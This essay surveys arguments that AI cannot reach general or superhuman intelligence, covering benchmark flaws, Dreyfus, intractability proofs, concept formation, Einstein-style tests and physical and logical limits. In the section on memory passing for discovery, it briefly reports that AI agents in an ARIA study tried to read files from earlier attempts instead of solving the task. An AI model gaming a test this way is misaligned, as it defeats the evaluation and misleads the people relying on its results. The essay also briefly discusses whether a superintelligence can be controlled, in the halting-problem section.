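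The point about data is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle. But it concerns what people can measure, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Their position is therefore weaker than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests. It also leaves room for cruder simulations, such as the fruit-fly simulation described earlier, which made mostly correct predictions without modelling individual particles.

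Landgrebe and Smith's last reply weakens their case. A living person's brain also follows only one history, and no person can fully predict an open environment. A simulation that followed a possible history of a brain thinking, talking and learning would presumably display the abilities they consider impossible for a machine.

### Matching a person without predicting one

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects that the book uses "cannot" to mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no possible mathematics can. The argument depends on the second meaning, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first. He finds no proof about complex systems like the proof by contradiction that no program can solve the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith reply that modelling such systems would take discoveries even more far-reaching than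 calculus. They also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought such an advance impossible. Their view is a reason for pessimism, but experts have misjudged the future of mathematics before.

Rapaport also distinguishes simulation from emulation, which correspond roughly to weak and strong equivalence, discussed earlier. He thinks most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation, in which case step 2 is false. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

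Advanced AI may not even need to simulate human intelligence, if that means predicting what a particular person would do. A hospital can replace a good doctor without knowing what that doctor would have said to each patient. The new doctor needs to treat patients about as well, but may make different choices. Similarly, AlphaZero plays better chess than any grandmaster without being able to predict a grandmaster's next move.

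Simon uses hurricanes to make a related distinction. Nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but scientists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. An exact digital copy of a particular person might need the first kind of model, but AGI only has to be a new member of the class of intelligent systems, and it need not be as complex as a brain.

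Rapaport's accusation that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection is a little unfair, because they ask for an "adequate" model. Simon reads this as one that predicts well enough for the task, so how well it must predict depends on how well people cope with their surroundings. Simon points out that we deal with hurricanes partly by using imperfect computer models of them. Either this counts as coping, and imperfect models are good enough for it, or people can't cope with hurricanes, and AGI doesn't need to.

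Simon also doubts that software must lack the seven features of complex systems. While a neural network trains, for example, its weights change, and the network may settle into any of several states depending on its history. This resembles a brain only loosely, but it makes it harder to distinguish sharply between complex organisms and predictable machines.

### What flawed benchmarks show

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI's test results, which many people find more convincing than any theory, are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems on which leading models scored around 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The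 staff also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions, probably because the solutions were in their training data.

Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. The newer test includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is also harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference. They cite similar problems with other benchmarks. When researchers hid incorrect options in multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess what they were. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score.

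These are good reasons to distrust a high score on an old public test. Leaked answers raise scores, but other flaws lower them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a broken benchmark does not show that a model lacks the ability, and that models still make measurable, if smaller, gains on tests that resist contamination.

They also predict that tests built from new and constantly changing material will show that machines cannot handle sequences absent from their training data. Some results already count against this. An AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture when no training set contained a proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which memorised answers alone would not explain, although training on similar games may have helped it.

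Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics and small games follow fixed rules. Their book already accepted that machines could excel in such settings, and gave the Go program AlphaGo as an example. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are closer to the unfamiliar, loosely defined tasks they have in mind. Every model fell short, but the best ones still met most of the requirements. A model that could not deal with such tasks at all should have done much worse.

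The book's argument is harder to defend for conversation. Rapaport quotes its claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to reply appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. He adds that ChatGPT, which appeared a few months after the book, arguably does this, though he denies that it understands what it says. The book's claim was about appropriate replies, so a lack of understanding would not make it correct.

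### Finding new uses for things

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives a different argument that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, an opportunity for action that something offers a particular creature. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind, and an insect can land on.

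A general intelligence must be able to discover new affordances. Someone with a screwdriver can drive in a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a message on a wall. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance, because they depend on the user's goals and on what else is around, and that no rule exists for deducing the next use from the previous ones. They conclude that organisms can find truly new uses but algorithms cannot, because an algorithm works within possibilities that someone has defined beforehand. Kauffman and Roli see the same process in evolution. In a passage quoted in *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology*, they describe possible uses as affordances that variation and natural selection seize.

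Probably nobody can write the complete list, but a program can produce results without having a list of them. An adding machine doesn't store every possible sum, nor does a language model store every sentence it might write. A robot that could estimate an object's shape, weight and stiffness could test whether the object suited a new goal, even if nobody had ever used it for that purpose. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* takes this view, arguing that insight into new uses must be computable from memories of past actions and perceptions. It proposes a design for a robot that would learn this way, though a design doesn't show that the robot would work.

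A defender might say that the robot could consider only the properties its designers had given it a way to describe, and that a new use may depend on a property nobody thought of. A 1996 experiment suggests a way around this. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The algorithm tried each candidate on a real, reconfigurable chip and kept those that worked best. The winning circuit relied on parts of the chip that had no normal connection to its output. When Thompson disabled those parts, the circuit stopped working properly. The algorithm had exploited physical effects that its description of the chip did not include.

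Thompson's algorithm needed the real chip to make its discovery, and it did not understand the result. Natural selection does not understand its discoveries either, and a robot can also try things out in the real world. If blind variation and selection can find new uses in nature, the fact that nobody can list those uses in advance does not stop an algorithm from finding them by experiment.

In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots based on language models for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. The objects are familiar, so some of the chatbots' answers may have come from their training data. The test also asked only for suggestions, which are easier to make than to carry out.

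### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when leading AI researchers were trying to write down intelligence as facts and rules. Landgrebe and Smith credit him with seeing that this approach would fail, because only a tiny part of our mental activity results in explicit, logical statements.

Dreyfus drew on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described how people deal with the world before they reflect on it. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an experienced driver hears the engine straining and changes gear without consulting a rule. Dreyfus called such fluent, unreflective skill "coping" and thought it typical of expertise, from chess to nursing.

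He also argued that rules can't explain how people know what is relevant. A program with a million facts must select the ones that matter at the moment. If it uses rules to do this, it needs more rules to determine when those apply, and so on without end. In his view, people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits already make some things stand out.

In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended this criticism to neural networks, which had seemed to escape it because they learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. There are many ways to generalise from a set of examples, and a network may generalise in a way that no person would. In a strong form of the replication claim, the brothers suggested that a network would need human-like needs and emotions, and a body that could move and get hurt, before it could learn from its own experience to generalise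 as people do.

Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. The later argument has held up less well, because language models usually pick out what matters in a question, although they have no bodies and nobody gave them rules of relevance. They probably learned to do this from text written by people with bodies, as a defender of the argument could point out, but that means a machine can acquire much of our sense of relevance second-hand. The models' poor judgement in Epoch AI's tests suggests that they have not acquired all of it.

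Critics of Dreyfus also had a human example, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She had been blind from birth and had never learned to use her hands. She had gained most of her knowledge from books that others read to her, yet she was highly intelligent and articulate. Dreyfus replied that she had a body with feelings and needs, and had lived among other people. Her case still shows that general intelligence needs much less physical skill than his examples suggest, but not that a mind can do without a body.

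Even if intelligence required a body, that would not rule out AGI, because engineers can build robots, and a robot could learn by moving around and handling things. Dreyfus's argument would limit AI permanently only if the body had to be a living human one, and the importance of bodily skill does not show that it must be.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, but claims to prove that developers cannot produce it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

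They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than a fixed length K that satisfies:

chance of a suitable behaviour ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε

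Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them suit each situation. Choosing at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that by a small margin, ε. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Both the margin and this chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation.

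A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given a standard but unproved assumption about computation. The rest of the argument is:

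1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, as if they were examples of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, almost certainly, none does.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

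Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems are "decoys" that look human in casual tests but behave differently from humans in an enormous number of situations. They also conclude that better systems would still be far off, and that claims that AGI will inevitably arrive soon must be false.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the flaw in step 2. D starts out as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples, including some as patternless as encrypted text. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on those. If D can be any distribution that can be sampled efficiently, the theorem shows only that some easily computed functions are very hard to learn, which computer scientists have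 known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that nothing in the proof depends on human behaviour. One could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet" and conclude that networks can't learn to label those photographs, which they have done since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. As in misuses of the no free lunch theorems, the mistake is to leave out the structure of the problem. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which a method with suitable inductive biases can exploit.

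One could try to repair the argument by finding human behaviour that has no pattern. With pencil and paper, people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting messages. A learner that saw only the original and encrypted messages might never discover how they are connected. But Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads. Seeing their written working would also make the procedure easier to learn, and the training data might include a program for it. If a learner failed only because someone had hidden the key, we would learn nothing interesting about AGI from the failure.

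Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is truly intractable, he reasons, either an absurdly unlikely event happened here or P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly find any answer they can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt. But evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success shows that some physical process can produce human intelligence, not that machine learning can do so from data. Guerzhoy acknowledges that no one has proved that learning from human data is tractable.

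## Whether human concepts are a ceiling for AI

Even if developers can train capable AI systems without understanding them, the training material might limit what those systems can do. Large language models learn from what people have written, so they learn concepts that people already had. If they can't form new ones, they would be limited to existing human concepts, however well anyone understands minds.

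### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list an "abstraction barrier" among the possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence. This is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. One of their examples is force, a concept that models can use fluently but learned from people, who worked it out slowly by watching and testing how things move. They think current models have no mechanism for discovering force or causality from scratch. On this view, fast-rising benchmark scores show mastery of knowledge that people have already defined, and models may be superhuman only in speed and memory.

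Genewein and colleagues also offer a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They are probably right, but no person could have done it either. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and in between many people made new measurements and built one concept on another. A fairer test would be to give a model the material that one scientist had and see whether it can take one such step.

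The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper. He argues that computation alone cannot discover basic concepts, whatever its training data, because only a being with experiences can connect physical reality to symbols. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes his wider argument, which is mainly about consciousness. Lerchner holds that computation is a description that a "mapmaker" applies to a physical process, as when people decide to read a certain voltage as a 1. In his view, giving the computer cameras and motors doesn't help, because its program still works only on numbers that the sensors produce by a scheme someone else chose.

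Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, that does not establish a limit on what AI can do. He would also have to show that forming a useful concept requires conscious experience, and not just a way to group observations and test whether the grouping improves predictions.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may have to learn by interacting with the world, forming concepts from sensor data and testing them. That could overcome the barrier if it exists because models learn from human text, but not if it exists because they lack subjective experience, since a robot would still be computing with numbers. They also suggest that huge groups of fast systems might achieve far more than any human organisation while using only existing concepts, even if no single system got much beyond human level. This would work whatever the cause of the barrier.

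### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, divide the problem into a vocabulary gap and a verifier gap. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and keeping them for reuse, instead of recombining old ones. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its benefits may appear only later.

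They require a new concept to save more than it costs across a family of tasks:

length of the concept's definition + total length of solutions with it < total length of solutions without it

Suppose 20 programming tasks take 100 lines each. A new concept takes 60 lines to define and shortens each solution to 70 lines, so the total falls from 2,000 lines to 60 + 20 × 70 = 1,460. For a single task, the total would rise from 100 lines to 130. Cao and Yang also require that the concept let the system solve some tasks it could not solve before, with the same amount of searching.

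As written, the two conditions count too many things as concepts. Cao and Yang give an unsolved task an infinite length. If even one task can be solved only with a new concept, the total length without that concept is infinite, so any finite total with it is an improvement. The stored answer to one hard problem would therefore count as a concept, provided the system could already solve the other tasks. Counting reductions in length only on tasks the system could already solve would fix this, and would preserve the sensible idea that a concept is valuable because it can be reused.

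Cao and Yang's main example is number. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model with no exposure to mathematics, and they say that no current system would invent the concept. But a very primitive version has appeared. In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues found that a network trained only to label photographs had units that each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, largely regardless of the dots' size and arrangement. The network couldn't add two quantities or use number to solve a new problem, so it lacked the reusable concept that Cao and Yang have in mind.

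Cao and Yang accept one limited exception, DreamCoder, a program that writes small programs. It searches its own solutions for recurring fragments, saves them as new functions, and uses them on later tasks. But Cao and Yang object that people gave it the programming language, the tasks and the test of success.

The verifier gap is harder to close. A drug trial may take years, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. Much of the value of concepts such as entropy and the gene lay in theories and technologies that nobody could describe until the concepts existed. People face this gap too. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900. Scientists cope partly because many of them pursue ideas with no obvious use, and Cao and Yang suggest that AI may need similar populations of explorers.

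### Looking for laws in raw data

Some researchers have tested whether smaller, specialised systems can find physical concepts for themselves. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues gave a program raw video of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). The program estimated that predicting the motion took about 4.7 variables, while physicists use four (two angles and two speeds of rotation). Two of the program's variables loosely matched the angles, but the team could not interpret the others.

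One attempt to have AI find the law of gravity failed, and another succeeded. *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of an article in *Nature*, describes the failure. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

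Pablo Lemos and colleagues had done better in 2022, when their method recovered Newton's formula for gravity from 30 years of data on the real solar system. But they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into it, so it already had the concept of force and only had to find the formula for this one force. The contrast fits the abstraction barrier well, but the systems were small and had quite different designs, so the missing concept may not explain the whole difference.

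### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a more ambitious test. Developers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had already argued in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models would fail a test like this. He distinguishes between induction, which generalises from many cases; deduction, which works out what follows from a rule; and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He thinks models are good at induction and quickly mastering deduction but structurally incapable of abduction, which Einstein described as a jump from experience to axioms. His main evidence is that Einstein had too little data calling for general relativity to have reached it by generalising. Zahavy does not think the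 limit applies to every possible machine, and he proposes that models able to simulate the physical world could supply what is missing.

Special relativity shows what such a jump adds. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for small differences in the travel time of light that the Earth's motion through the "ether" should cause, and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein could also account for the measurement, but he dropped the ether and changed the concepts of space and time instead.

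Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes his test less suitable for detecting a jump. Einstein realised in 1907 that nobody in a closed lift could tell gravity from acceleration, and published this principle well before 1911. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could therefore have learned it from its training data. Completing the theory from there would be an astonishing achievement, but much of the remaining work was the kind of mathematics that Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do. A test of the jump would need a cutoff before 1907.

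Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), only on text written before 1900. According to Zhang, Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, often because it was imitating phrases from old texts. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, which already contains much of the insight behind general relativity, but the model still did not reach the theory.

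A larger model called talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie*, but their results concern other abilities. In one test, they showed talkie a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones, although programming languages did not exist in 1930. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In its best answer, it took a function that shifts each letter forward by five places and changed a plus sign to a minus, so that the function shifted the letters back. That suggests some grasp of how one operation undoes another, but it is far from inventing a concept.

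### Why a small model's failure proves little

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For talkie, this gives about 2 × 10²² operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 15 times as much, and it could not solve any of Chollet's puzzles. Models of that size don't make scientific breakthroughs even when they train on modern text. Hla's model is smaller still, so its failure is very weak evidence that old concepts were holding it back.

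Historical text is also harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. Too little text from before 1907 may survive to ever run the Einstein test at the scale of today's best models, at least with today's training methods.

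One alternative is to use modern models and test them on discoveries made after their training data ends. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes this approach and links discovery to "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The underlying idea is an old statistical rule:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ things seen exactly once ÷ all observations

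If 15 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 15 per cent. Many monofacts likewise suggest that a lot remains unseen, and the paper argues that they drive a model's ability to make discoveries. But a model passes the tests by producing exactly the right output, so people must be able to write down the answer beforehand. The tests can therefore show that a model finds new facts, but they are weaker evidence about whether it forms new concepts.

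### How memory can pass for discovery

Success on an Einstein test could also mislead, because a single modern footnote in a reprinted physics book might give a historical model the idea it was meant to discover. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed too modern, but talkie still picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

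Another source of modern influence on the version of talkie that answers questions is its developers' use of Claude models to judge its replies and hold practice conversations with it. Willison (2026), a software developer who tried it, made this point about its purity. When he asked it for an SVG, a modern image format, of a pelican riding a bicycle, its reply was that someone had made one in 1860.

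It is hard to check that a model has no knowledge of events after its cutoff date. One method measures the model's "surprise", or how poorly it predicts descriptions of those events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840, shows why high surprise is weak evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. Surprise at events after 1840, compared with a modern model's, was also about 9 per cent higher in a model whose training text included the history book used for the test. Later events may be harder to predict for a model trained mostly on old text.

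Another method is to ask the model directly about events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A right answer about a later event suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, which weak models often can't.

When a model's training data already contains the discoveries, researchers can disguise the problem instead. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries without their field's technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this disguise can matter. A model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did and Lorentz's did not, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

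| Episode | Real names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| **All 60 trials** | **87%** | **48%** |

With the names disguised, the model did no better than guessing overall, so it had apparently recognised the famous episodes instead of reasoning about them. Relativity was the exception, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable even when the symbols are renamed. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 35 per cent of the disguised trials.

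Stronger systems may find other ways to get around a test. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, asked AI agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. When files from earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of experimenting.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero avoids the problem of leaked human ideas, because it learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for concepts that human players lack. They started with positions in which AlphaZero strongly preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the network's internal activity along both. Then they searched for a simple pattern *v* that was always at least as strong in the preferred line:

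minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · (activity in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity in the rejected line)

Making the sum small leaves most entries of *v* at zero, so the pattern depends on only a few parts of the network's activity.

Many such patterns could be meaningless, so the team kept only those that were teachable and new. A pattern was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from a few example positions and then choose better moves in positions it hadn't seen. It was new if activity from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activity from human games did.

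Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. Four players are too few to rule out practice as the cause, and some of the concepts may be unusual combinations of ideas that players already had. Still, AlphaZero trained without any human games and apparently formed concepts that some of the world's best players could learn.

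This counts against the strongest version of Lerchner's argument, because AlphaZero only computes. It doesn't refute the version about training data, because that version concerns systems that learn mainly from people. If anything, it supports the suggestion that a system can get past the barrier by interacting with a world, although AlphaZero's world was a board game with known rules and a clear winner.

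### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics test the full ability of language models, and leaked answers can't easily spoil the test because nobody had the answers. ifanr's *AI Can't Come Up with the Next "Wang's Conjecture"* (2026) describes two results from July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about half a century, in three pages. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped mathematicians find a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that had stood for 87 years.

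Larger results followed. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, for spaces of any dimension. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's 2025 proof for three dimensions took 127 pages. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

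*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a system might find by clever searching without any new idea, made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. So AI's success does not come mainly from finding counterexamples.

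It is harder to tell whether the proofs contain new concepts. Although people had posed all these problems in human terms, solving them could still have produced new concepts. Évariste Galois developed the concept of a group, now central to algebra, while answering an old question about which equations have solutions of a certain form. A proof checker can't show whether an idea is new, because it only checks that each step is valid.

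Opinions about the results fall between the extremes. When AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress. In Zhang's account, he said that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force, but that it had drawn together ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's sudden leap. The ifanr columnist, writing after the July results, still sided with Zahavy and believed that AI could prove hard conjectures but could not have come up with Einstein's lift.

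The sceptics may be right that AI has only recombined existing concepts, but mathematicians had the same definitions and theorems for decades and did not find these proofs. If human concepts are a ceiling for AI, that ceiling is therefore much higher than what people have achieved with them, and a system could stay below it and still far outperform every human expert in a field.

The ceiling may be lower in sciences that depend more on finding the right concept. Kenneth Chang (2026) reports in *AI Upended Mathematics. Is Physics Next?* that AI has transformed parts of mathematics, but that in physics it is not enough to generalise from what people already know. Mullainathan thinks an AI scientist would need to combine human knowledge with real-world data and skill in handling mathematical objects. He would judge it by how simple its theories are, how much they explain and how accurately they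 predict.

The verifier gap remains even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, many of them in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean can confirm that the proofs are correct, but mathematicians will learn which of the new definitions are worth keeping only by trying to use them elsewhere, which can take decades. Galois died in 1832, his main work on equations appeared in print in 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to make groups a standard tool.

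## Limits that would remain with full understanding

Even if AI systems could form new concepts freely and people understood exactly how, those systems would still face limits that apply to any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues sort these limits into six kinds and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. |
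| Real time | Finding out what a drug does to people over ten years takes ten years, unless a simulation can stand in for them. |
| Physical manipulation | Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 million joules, however clever the rocket's designer. |
| Ignorance | Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly. |
| Computational complexity | Some puzzles may take impossibly long to solve even though their answers are easy to check. |
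| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. |

This list rules out omnipotence, but it is much less useful for predicting what AI will do. Genewein and colleagues admit that it does not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. That depends on how far each limit is from what people can do now.

### Energy, speed and space

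In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. The minimum is:

energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

On the brain's 20 watts, a computer at Landauer's limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second were probably enough to match a brain, given the right software. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, a computer at the limit could run about 7,000 times that fast on the same power. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 240 million times as much energy per operation as the minimum for erasing one bit. A computer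 that never erased anything could in principle avoid this minimum.

The speed of light constrains a system more when its parts are far apart. Light travels ten centimetres during one tick of a three-gigahertz chip. A signal from London to Sydney takes at least 57 milliseconds, or 170 million ticks, so a mind spread across the planet could not act as a single fast mind. But even the fastest human nerves carry signals at only about 120 metres a second, 2.5 million times slower than light.

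Physicists have also estimated the most that a given amount of matter can compute. One estimate, Bremermann's limit, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Computers are so far below this limit that it is no practical obstacle to AI surpassing people.

### What no program can do

Turing's work of 1936 led to a proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. The argument goes like this:

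1. Suppose there is a program, H, that takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops. If H answers that D runs for ever, D stops.
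5. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

The argument holds no matter who wrote H or how clever they were. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) extends the limit from programs to all machines. He argues that a machine must obey the laws of physics, and he relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness involves physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, people might have an ability that ordinary computers lack, but engineers could try to build machines that use the same physics.

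The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it leaves open how many particular programs someone can settle. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. Those that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps.

People sometimes overlook this difference when they apply the halting problem to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, because a general test of whether it will do harm would also solve the halting problem. Fox replies that the standard theorem behind such arguments does not apply to every trait people might want in a machine, so a test for some of those traits may be possible.

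Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem puts a related limit on mathematics. If a consistent set of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list the axioms, there are statements the set can neither prove nor refute. For instance, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether there is an infinite set larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. A superintelligence could adopt a new axiom that settles the matter, but it would need a reason to believe that axiom other than a proof from the standard ones.

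### Proved limits and conjectured ones

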